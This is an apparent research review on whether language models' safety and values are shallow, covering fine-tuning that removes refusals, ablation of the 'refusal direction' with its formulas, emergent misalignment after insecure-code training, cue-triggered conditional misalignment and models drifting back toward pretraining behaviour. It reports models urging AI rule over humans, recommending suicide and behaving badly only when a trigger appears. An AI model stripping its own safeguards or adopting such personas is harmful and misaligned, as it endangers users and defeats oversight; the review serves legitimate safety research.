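| First dataset, jailbreaks | 57.50% | 48.85% | 37.25% |

The figures for direct requests come from phrase matching, which can mislead, but average harmfulness scores from a judging model moved in the same direction. The choice of data also mattered, since a third harmless dataset caused almost no loss of safety even without special care.

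Others think some conflict between safety and new abilities is unavoidable. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how well fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding a new ability. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that weight changes that improve performance on a new task tend to oppose those that preserve safety. These findings are compatible with the reply, because a trade-off can exist even if most users lose far more safety than it requires. Kim and colleagues found such a trade-off themselves when they weighted the average more heavily towards the older weights. Unsafe replies disappeared, but the model's score for following instructions fell from 4.33 to 3.29 out of 10.

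Their work makes the accidental losses weaker evidence against attractors, but it is not evidence for one. Small updates keep a model near its starting point, and averaging pulls it back there because the trainer set it up to do so. Neither shows that the model's values return on their own. Kim and colleagues use "safety basin" to mean a region of weights in which the model still refuses harmful requests, and a model outside that region need not move back.

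### From shallow refusals to shallow values

The claim that a model's values are shallow because its safety training can be removed cheaply combines two inferences. The first is that the trained behaviour is shallow because removing it costs little, and the second is that the values are shallow because the behaviour is.

The first is reasonable but needs a comparison. Abilities survived in these experiments partly because nobody was trying to remove them. A short fine-tuning run could probably also teach a model to give wrong answers to sums, and few people would conclude that its grasp of arithmetic had been shallow. Random damage is a fairer test because it doesn't target any particular behaviour. When Kim and colleagues added enough random noise to a model's weights to eliminate its refusals, its usefulness fell only slightly. Together with the evidence about opening words, this makes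 a good case that refusal in these models was shallow.

The second inference works only if the refusals expressed values, and in Llama 2 many of them probably did not. In tests with harmful requests, the seven-billion-parameter chat model opened 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Interconnects reported that the chat models refused innocent questions, such as how to kill a process (stop a computer program), and up to 27% of requests that merely looked dangerous. Meta counted such mistakes on only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Still, a model that refused out of concern for people would have no reason to refuse a question about stopping a program. Alarming words seem to have triggered many refusals whether or not anyone could be harmed.

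After fine-tuning removed their refusals, the models still retained some of what they had learned about harm. When Lermen and colleagues asked their fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model how to manipulate a partner into staying, it called manipulation "a complex and often unethical practice" and then listed tactics. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations indicate harm increasingly clearly as it writes a harmful answer, although researchers can detect this most easily when they insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights instead of erasing it.

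The base model turns safe after a few words of refusal, which slightly supports the view that models learn goodness from text. That view predicts that light training can bring good behaviour back, and this result is close to that prediction. But the base model may simply have learned that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing. The stripped model's comment on manipulation is also a problem for the view that it still cared, because its disapproval made no difference to the help it gave.

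If Llama 2's refusals were mostly a reaction to alarming words, neither their presence in the released model nor their removal is much evidence of whether the model had good values. Anyone who dismisses refusal as a surface habit to defend the claim that capable AI settles into good values therefore cannot also count the refusals of today's models as evidence that those models are good.

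## The refusal direction: what is lost when refusal is ablated

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it is hard to tell exactly what it removed from a model. Ablation removes a single component of the activations, which lets researchers see what else changes. A model whose refusals came from good values might keep those values after ablation or lose some of them along with the refusals, while a model that had only a habit of refusing would lose just that habit.

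### Erasing one direction

Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is the origin of the method, found the refusal direction by taking averages. Let μ₁ be a model's average activation on harmful requests and μ₀ its average activation on harmless ones. The refusal direction is

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

Dividing by the length of the difference gives r a length of 1, so that it records only a direction. For any activation x, the dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. Ablation subtracts exactly that much:

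x′ = x − (r·x) r

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), then r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3r = (1.8, 2.4) from x leaves x′ = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of r and x′ is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so x′ has no component along r.

A direction along which a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests might only track the requests' vocabulary, without causing refusals. Arditi and colleagues ruled this out by showing that, in 13 chat models, erasing the component along this direction suppressed refusal and adding it induced refusal. They acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. It could represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for.

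The models kept most of their abilities. The largest model in each of five families scored within 1.5 points of its original result on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. All five did slightly worse, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA is a special case because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. Later ablations have sometimes done more damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports that arithmetic scores changed by anything from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the model and the version of the technique.

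Some ablated models also still responded to instructions to behave safely. When Meta's standard safety instructions came before each request, the ablated seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 22.6% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 79.9% without the instructions. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Alibaba's Qwen models complied with roughly three-quarters or more either way. The ablated Llama 2 models could evidently still withhold harmful answers, though they no longer did so by default. This doesn't show that they retained any concern for safety, because a model can follow an instruction to be safe without it.

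### One direction, a cone or something more diffuse

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction controls refusal, like a switch, or refusal draws on many parts of a model's activations. In the second case, refusal would be harder to separate from everything else the model has learned.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The regions are cones. A cone built on the directions b₁ to bₖ contains every mixture

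λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, where no λ is negative

All the models had refusal cones, with up to five dimensions, so none had a unique refusal direction. But each direction in a cone can control refusal by itself, so a cone makes refusal no harder to remove than a single direction would.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. These included refusing to help with a crime, declining to give professional advice, and objecting that a question leaves out necessary information. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Gemma model, the cosine between the directions for two kinds of refusal was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to 0 for several pairs.

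Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the researchers added more of a direction, the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. One made a model stress that it was not human, and another made it claim to be confused. The effects may be similar partly because a cosine of 0.5 is a large overlap, since two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine near 0. If a direction has a cosine of 0.5 with a shared refusal direction, pushing an activation 10 units along the first also moves it 5 units along the second. Joad and colleagues also found a small core of internal features common to the different kinds of refusal, along with many features specific to a style or topic.

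When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Ablation can also change the form of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that erasing one component of the refusal direction in a Gemma model cut formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the replies deflected the request without openly refusing it, and a search for stock refusal phrases could count these replies as compliance.

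Other results favour the simpler picture, in which refusal depends mainly on one direction. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites work on Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones adjusted it. Young also finds that newer releases are not uniformly harder to ablate, and points out that refusal can have several dimensions without it taking several to remove it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) suggests that the number of dimensions depends on the kind of refusal, because refusals of harmful requests occupied fewer than mistaken refusals of harmless ones.

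The clearest exception is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose removal stopped it from refusing. Removing one candidate turned 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and removing another turned none. Removing a third eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the replies incoherent. GPT-OSS-20B was the only one of the four models he tested that reasons at length before it answers, though a single case can't show that reasoning made the difference. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found signs, in just four models, that larger models spread complex behaviours over more dimensions, so size may matter too.

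For chat models of moderate size, then, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Refusal has several parts, but a shared component controls most of it. We can't tell what that component is connected to in the model just from the fact that it acts like a switch for refusal.

### What models still know about harm

Zhao and colleagues showed that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. Some of their best evidence came from harmful requests that a model had wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused. At the last word of the request, the activations grouped mostly by harm. A wrongly accepted request resembled other harmful requests there, so the model had encoded the harm even though it went on to comply. A few formatting tokens later, just before the reply, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same request resembled the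 harmless ones that the model accepts.

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1. If two directions have cosine c, ablating one leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. Ablating refusal should therefore leave the harmfulness direction almost intact, with about 99.5% of its length. If the cosine were 0.6, only 80% would remain.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, caught 45.5%. For Qwen, the detector did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3. The signal's influence on refusal also varies between models. Pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, but the effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen.

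Models represent more about morality than harmfulness, and Reblitz-Richardson tested how much refusal depends on the rest. In Olmo 3, he swapped parts of the activations between paired requests that were similar but called for opposite moral verdicts. Swapping 16 directions of moral content reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on the model's moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping the single harm direction affected refusal at least as much, reproducing 33% of the full effect. It seems that refusal in this model depends on a narrow cue for harm and that moral judgement draws on much more. But the test used only 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for a related measure of the gap included zero.

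Llama 3.1 8B was different. Swapping moral content there reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. If refusal draws that widely on moral content, ablating it should do more damage, and it did. Reblitz-Richardson tested moral judgement on 48 scenarios before and after ablation:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral judgements correct, before and after |
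|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.5%, 0% | 75%, 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100%, 0% | 87.5%, 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90%, 47.5% | 75%, 60.4% |

The changes in Olmo and Qwen were within the range he got by erasing random directions, but Llama's drop from 36 correct answers to 29 was far outside it. Ablation damaged Llama's moral judgement before it affected refusal at all. At half strength, the model already gave four fewer correct answers, while its refusal rate was still 90%.

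These results come from small models and a short test, but they show that removing refusal doesn't affect moral judgement the same way in every model. In Olmo, and probably in Qwen, it leaves moral judgement roughly unchanged. In Llama, refusal and moral judgement share some mechanisms, and the edit that removes refusal also damages moral judgement.

### Decisions with nothing to refuse

If ablation removed only refusal, it would not change how a model performs tasks it never refuses. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* with forecasts of Polish share prices, which the original models never refused to make. Two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, and an abliterated version of each read the same analysts' notes and predicted whether a share would rise or fall. Each of the four models did this five times for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

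The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had recorded the prediction of greater optimism before collecting the data. Both abliterated models also used fewer words of doubt when arguing against their own forecasts. Their reported confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. None of the four models had any skill at predicting the market, so the extra optimism did not come from better judgement.

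General damage probably does not explain the shift in Qwen, because its two versions followed the task's instructions equally well. But Fafuła did not include models with a random edit of similar size, the control that made the Llama result convincing, so another change to the weights might have produced the same optimism.

A greater tendency to agree could explain part of such shifts. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) compared how readily models agreed with opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan's sovereignty. After ablation, a model called Bolt agreed somewhat more with both sides. A Qwen model instead moved away from Beijing's side. In English, its average probability of agreeing with statements on that side fell from 0.50 to 0.34, while for the opposing side it rose from 0.38 to 0.61. Perhaps the training that made the model avoid the subject also made it favour Beijing's side, and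 ablation weakened both effects. Some bias remained, since the answers still depended heavily on whether the question was in English, traditional Chinese characters or simplified Chinese characters.

Such side effects can arise because ablation may change any feature that is not at right angles to r. In the example above, it changed the second number in x from 0 to −2.4. If another part of the network had used that number as a measure of optimism, the edit would have unintentionally changed the model's optimism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a broadly similar connection in many current models, where the mechanisms behind refusal are in tension with those that let a model notice when researchers have planted a concept in its activations.

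Fafuła compares the change in forecasts to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, but optimism about share prices is not bad behaviour. Although the side effects are good evidence that ablation removes or alters more than refusal, they are poor evidence about values, because a model could become more optimistic without any change in the weight it gives to harm.

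### A switch, or values behind it

These experiments can be interpreted in two ways. Safety training may give a model some concern about harm and a mechanism that turns this concern into refusals, in which case ablation removes only the mechanism. Or training may add only a refusal mechanism, without any concern about harm.

Models still recognise harm after refusal is ablated, but this fits both readings, because a model could keep that knowledge without any inclination to act on it. Moral judgement scores have the same weakness, since they measure only whether a model can give the right verdict, which may not affect what it does.

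Unchanged moral scores may also be weak evidence that a model's moral judgment is intact. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that ablating a direction for morality itself did not reliably disrupt models' moral ratings. Only reversing the activations along that direction consistently weakened the match with human ratings. If erasing a morality direction can leave moral ratings roughly as they were, then steady scores after the removal of a refusal direction cannot show that nothing moral was lost. Llama's drop is stronger evidence, because there the test did detect a loss. It fits neither reading well, since the refusal direction in that model evidently carried some moral content.

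GPT-OSS-20B also fits the second reading poorly, at least if the switch is a reflex. When Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests he tried. When the argument was instead that a refused request was harmless, the model complied in six of ten cases. A reflex triggered by alarming words would not respond to arguments this way. But the arguments were false, and a model that cared about harm would ideally have checked them.

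An experiment to separate the readings would have to measure choices instead of knowledge, in situations where refusing is not an option. For example, a model might have to choose between a fast way of finishing a job and a slower one that spares a third party some harm. Nobody would mention the harm, and the model would lose points for being slow. The experiment would measure how often the model chose the slower way.

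Researchers would run the test on three versions of one model: one that had instruction training but no safety training, one that had both, and a copy of the second with its refusals ablated. These invented results show what each pattern would suggest:

| No safety training | Safety training | Safety training, refusals ablated | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 58% | Safety training added concern about harm, and ablation left it in place |
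| 10% | 11% | 10% | Safety training added only a switch |
| 10% | 60% | 14% | The concern depended on the same direction as refusal |
| 60% | 61% | 60% | The concern came from earlier training, and safety training added only a switch |

The share of the added concern that survives ablation is (A − B) / (S − B), where B, S and A are the percentages for the three versions in that order. This share is 96% (48/50) in the first row and 8% (4/50) in the third. Safety training adds almost nothing in the second and fourth rows, so the ratio means little there and the first column matters more. The fourth pattern would support the idea that models learn goodness from text, even though it would also confirm that refusal was just a switch.

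The experiment would need two controls. The first would be a fourth version of the model with a random direction erased, to show whether any comparable edit has the same effect. The second would be to disturb the ablated model's representation of harm and check whether it stops choosing the slower way while still being able to do the job. If so, its choices depended on recognising the harm rather than on a general habit of picking the more careful-sounding option.

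Olmo 3 would be a good candidate for this comparison because its training data are public. Researchers could repeat its post-training without the safety examples, then compare the result with the released model and an ablated copy.

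## Models trained to comply and models trained to misbehave

Asking a model ordinary questions and checking for cruel or dangerous answers is one way to test whether a model that stops refusing also stops being good. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) did this with several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. A version trained to accept harmful requests behaved very differently from one trained to write unsafe code.

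### Insecure code and harmful requests

Betley and colleagues, who first released their result as a preprint in February 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without any warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, but its behavior also changed outside programming. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used a judging model to rate the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideas, and recommendations of violence or crime. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

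The researchers trained three other versions for comparison. One learned from secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class on security. The third learned to accept harmful requests, as models stripped of their safety training do. None of the three became misaligned in the way the insecure-code model had. The version trained to accept harmful requests still treated other users decently, whereas the insecure-code model might give an innocent user malicious advice, even though it usually refused openly harmful requests.

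In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee argued that the result was unsurprising, since narrow training could erase Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction for every topic. Betley and colleagues replied that losing refusals and giving harmful answers to harmless questions are different phenomena. Their own comparison supports them. If training on insecure code had only erased refusal, the model would have stopped refusing, and the version trained to comply would have shown the same misalignment.

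The referee's point about the size of the effect was better supported, since the size depends heavily on the questions. Misaligned answers were much rarer on 48 further questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, though the newer GPT-4.1 gave many more than GPT-4o did.

The effect also appears in open models. Betley and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and in its base model, which had no safety training to lose. The base model answered everything in code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming template, which makes its rate hard to compare with the others. In follow-up work cited in the *Peer Review File*, another open model, Qwen3-32B, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice, 14% after security advice and 5% after legal advice. Greater capability does not seem to protect a model. The effect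 was nearly absent in weaker models, while GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after training on insecure code.

### Does other good conduct survive?

Training that destroyed GPT-4o's refusals mostly did not damage its other good behaviour. If both had come from the same values, the other behaviour should have been damaged too. The removal of refusals is therefore weak evidence about whatever produces a model's other good behaviour. The surviving behaviour does not prove that the model has good values either, because a model can suggest a harmless hobby to a bored user without caring about anyone.

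Later work found some misalignment in a model trained to comply. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests, for testing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o on 44 questions, using a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley and colleagues had. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions. The model's training had included giving cruel insults and instructions for self-harm on request, and Wang and colleagues think it generalised from there.

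*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that many existing helpful-only models, both open and closed, showed emergent misalignment, flattery and incoherent characters. Fine-tuning a model not to refuse reproduced many of these faults. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that helpful-only models from Anthropic also had somewhat misaligned attitudes. Training a model to comply can evidently damage its character, though it doesn't have to. Much of the damage can be prevented by also training the model to have a consistent character.

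The method of removal matters too. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, stripped two open models in three ways: by ablation, by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and by fine-tuning on examples of such answers. All the stripped models complied almost completely, but their scores on other tests differed:

| Model and test | Original | Ablation | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
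|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, truthfulness | 62.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, judging virtues and vices | 92.2 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school mathematics | 83.8 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 55.0 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging virtues and vices | 87.0 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 2.4 |

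The collapse of the fine-tuned Llama is little evidence about its values, because the model could no longer do arithmetic either. The Llama trained by reinforcement learning is more informative, because it could still do mathematics but lost 10 points on truthfulness and almost 17 on virtues and vices. Ablation did the least harm. Reblitz-Richardson found that it damaged Llama's moral judgement, but here the model's score on questions of common-sense morality fell only from 70.8 to 66.9. Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat their training runs, and they acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have done more damage partly because of how they ran it.

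The models trained by reinforcement learning still rated harmful requests as violations of safety policy, much as the originals did. In Qwen, this knowledge could still affect behaviour. Like the ablated Llama 2 models, the Qwen model trained this way could hold back harmful answers when prompted. When an instruction to reflect on safety came before each request, the average harmfulness of its answers fell from 5.0 to 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the fine-tuned Qwen's score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. For Llama, the scores of both the reinforcement-learning and fine-tuned models fell to about 2.6.

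### Characters learned from text

Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence than the loss of refusals against the claim that capable AI settles into good values. A narrow fine-tuning run changed how GPT-4o behaved on subjects that the training examples didn't cover. Anyone who argues that fine-tuning changes only surface habits has to explain why this run, which was no more elaborate than those that remove refusals, had much broader effects.

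The leading explanation is that the model changes the character it is playing. Pretraining text contains the words of kind people, swindlers, satirists and villains, and a model trained to predict it learns to write as any of them. Later training makes it write as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code then favours characters who would write such code without saying so. Evans suggested in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the result is so broad because pretraining text contains few examples of people who sabotage Python programs but are otherwise honest and kind, and many more of people who are bad in many ways at once.

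Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of this account. If k is a character and D is the fine-tuning data, then

P(k given D) is proportional to P(k) × P(D given k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a weight of 0.9989 to a helpful character, 0.001 to a generally malicious one and 0.0001 to one that is malicious only when programming. The helpful character writes insecure code unasked with probability 0.05, and the other two do so with probability 0.8. After three examples of unrequested insecure code, the weights are about 0.18, 0.74 and 0.07. More examples would not raise the third character's weight above the second's, because both are equally likely to write such code and the second started with ten times the weight. If users had asked for the insecure code, the helpful character would have been as likely as the others to write it, and the weights would not have changed.

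The same reasoning suggests why training a model to comply has milder effects. Accepting harmful requests fits an obliging character who does whatever people ask and need not be cruel. It also fits a cruel character, so the outcome may depend on the tone and content of the examples. The formula should not be taken literally, though, because after 6,000 examples it would make the malicious character nearly certain, while GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time.

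Wang and colleagues found evidence for the account inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. The feature with the strongest influence, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to pretraining text that quotes morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. The researchers also rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, and some of these models wrote in their reasoning that they should adopt a "bad boy persona".

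Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of the activations before any bad fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning cannot have created it.

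*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, which is that bad fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether the assistant can turn malicious while that ability stays intact.

If the persona account is right, a model learns several characters from human text, and training can move it toward the good assistant or toward one of the others. The toy model with attractors at 1 and −1 fits this account better than a single bowl with good values at the bottom. The paper on the pre-existing subspace notes that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same direction in their activations, which is what an attractor would produce. But these models do not all misbehave in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely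 to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

Models could still settle into the good character from a wider range of starting points than into any other. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, misalignment appeared in their tests only once about three-quarters of the examples were insecure, but with health advice it appeared once a quarter of the examples were bad.

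### The cost of going back

Wang and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with programming, cut the rate to 0.5%.

The 6,000 examples were the size of the dataset, not the number needed to spoil the model, so the fifty-fold difference doesn't show that good behaviour is easier to train. When Betley and colleagues trained one open model on either secure or insecure code, the two versions began to diverge after about 40 training steps, and the repair of GPT-4o took 35. The models and settings differed, so we can conclude only that neither direction was clearly harder. The repair was incomplete. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned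 to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

The text-based version of the value attractor predicts that repair should take little training, so this result supports it. The support is weaker because GPT-4o had already had long training as a helpful assistant, which the repair may simply have reactivated. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* fits that reading, since it finds that features of the assistant character suppress the misaligned ones. The model also recovered through training on good examples, so whether fine-tuned models ever drift back towards earlier behaviour on their own is a separate question. Evans expects narrow good training to spread to other good behaviour much as bad training spreads, but he points out that developers want one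 specific and very reliable kind of goodness, while almost any kind of badness will do damage.

Restoring refusals seems to be harder than removing them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, using four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They use "misalignment" to mean compliance with harmful requests, not a malicious character. As few as 13 examples greatly increased compliance in three of the models, but most of the methods they tried had little effect on Google's Gemma 2. They used sets of 500 to 950 examples to repair the models and only partly succeeded. The method that generally restored safety best also lowered Llama 3.1's scores on general tests, and some attempted repairs made a model less safe.

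Zhang and colleagues then removed and repaired Llama 3.1's safety training five times in a row. With each round, the model complied somewhat less with harmful requests after removal and somewhat more after repair, while its general abilities declined slightly. A model with a strong pull towards safe behaviour should have become easier to repair, or at least no harder. They suggest that removal and repair differ because the examples do, since removal has to suppress one formulaic kind of reply, whereas repair has to teach many kinds of safe answer.

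The two sets of results come from different models and tests, but they fit the idea that refusal is an added habit and the assistant's character is more general. Examples of good work in one field restored most of that character, while several hundred examples aimed directly at safe answers did not fully restore refusal.

### Repairs that leave something behind

Ordinary questions may not reveal everything that bad training has done. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they told it to format its answers like the code in its bad training, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That rate is still small, but GPT-4o before the bad training gave no misaligned answers.

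The effect was much larger when the good and bad examples were mixed from the start. A GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions, but 25% of the time with the coding format. With 20% insecure code, the rate with the format was still 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, since the bad behaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training. They found that a slight resemblance can be enough when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

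These results weaken the suggestion that the good character has a wide basin of attraction. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment in their tests only when they used mostly insecure code, but a smaller share may already have produced a model that was bad only in certain contexts. The results also don't fit the toy model, in which a single number describes the system's values. A fine-tuned model can show one character in most conversations and another when a particular cue appears, so a repair that seems to have restored good values may have restored them only in the contexts it covered.

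One of Betley and colleagues' original controls, a model trained on insecure code that users had asked for, turned out to give misaligned answers sometimes. The GPT-4.1 version gave almost none to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with the same sort of classroom explanation as its training examples. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. A fair test of a model trained to comply would also ask it harmless questions in the style of the harmful requests it had learned to accept.

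## What fine-tuned models drift back to

If good values are an attractor, a model pushed away from them should tend to return. Repairing misaligned models with good examples did not test this. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. The 2025 version won a Best Paper award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

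### The argument from compression

Ji and colleagues start from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. An efficient code gives short labels to likely tokens, and the ideal label for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The better a model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits the dataset takes to store.

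We can treat all of a model's training data as one dataset that the model has to compress. A model of limited size cannot fit all of it perfectly, so it must fit some of it less well. As an invented example, suppose pretraining uses 1 trillion tokens and safety training uses 100 million. A change to the weights that saves 0.001 bits per token on the pretraining text shortens the code for that text by 1 billion bits. If the same change adds a whole bit per token on the safety examples, it lengthens their code by only 100 million bits. The combined code is 900 million bits shorter, even though the model now predicts the safety examples much worse.

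The main theorem concerns what happens when someone adds a small third dataset. Call the pretraining data D₁, the safety data D₂ and the later data D₃. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the later dataset grows, the model's fit to the safety data changes roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. In the example k is 10,000, so later training that shifts the fit to the pretraining data by 0.00001 bits per token would shift the fit to the safety data by about 0.1 bits per token. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

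The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Ji and colleagues name this as their main theoretical limitation, but two other problems seem more serious. First, the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the new data. Second, the paper confuses signs. It defines γ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a rise in γ should mean better compression, but it interprets a rise as a loss. The theorem therefore supports a large difference in how fast the two fits change, but only experiments can show the direction.

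### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested what they call resistance, the idea that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and saved three copies of each during training. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier copies, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. Returning to an earlier state produced a lower training loss, or average prediction error, in all 27 comparisons.

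Some of the gaps were tiny. For the smaller Llama 2, training from the third copy back to the first gave a loss of 0.285 on safety data, against 0.288 in the forward direction. The gap was larger on general instructions, at 0.167 against 0.235. A lower loss could also just mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, and none of the comparisons went all the way back to the base model.

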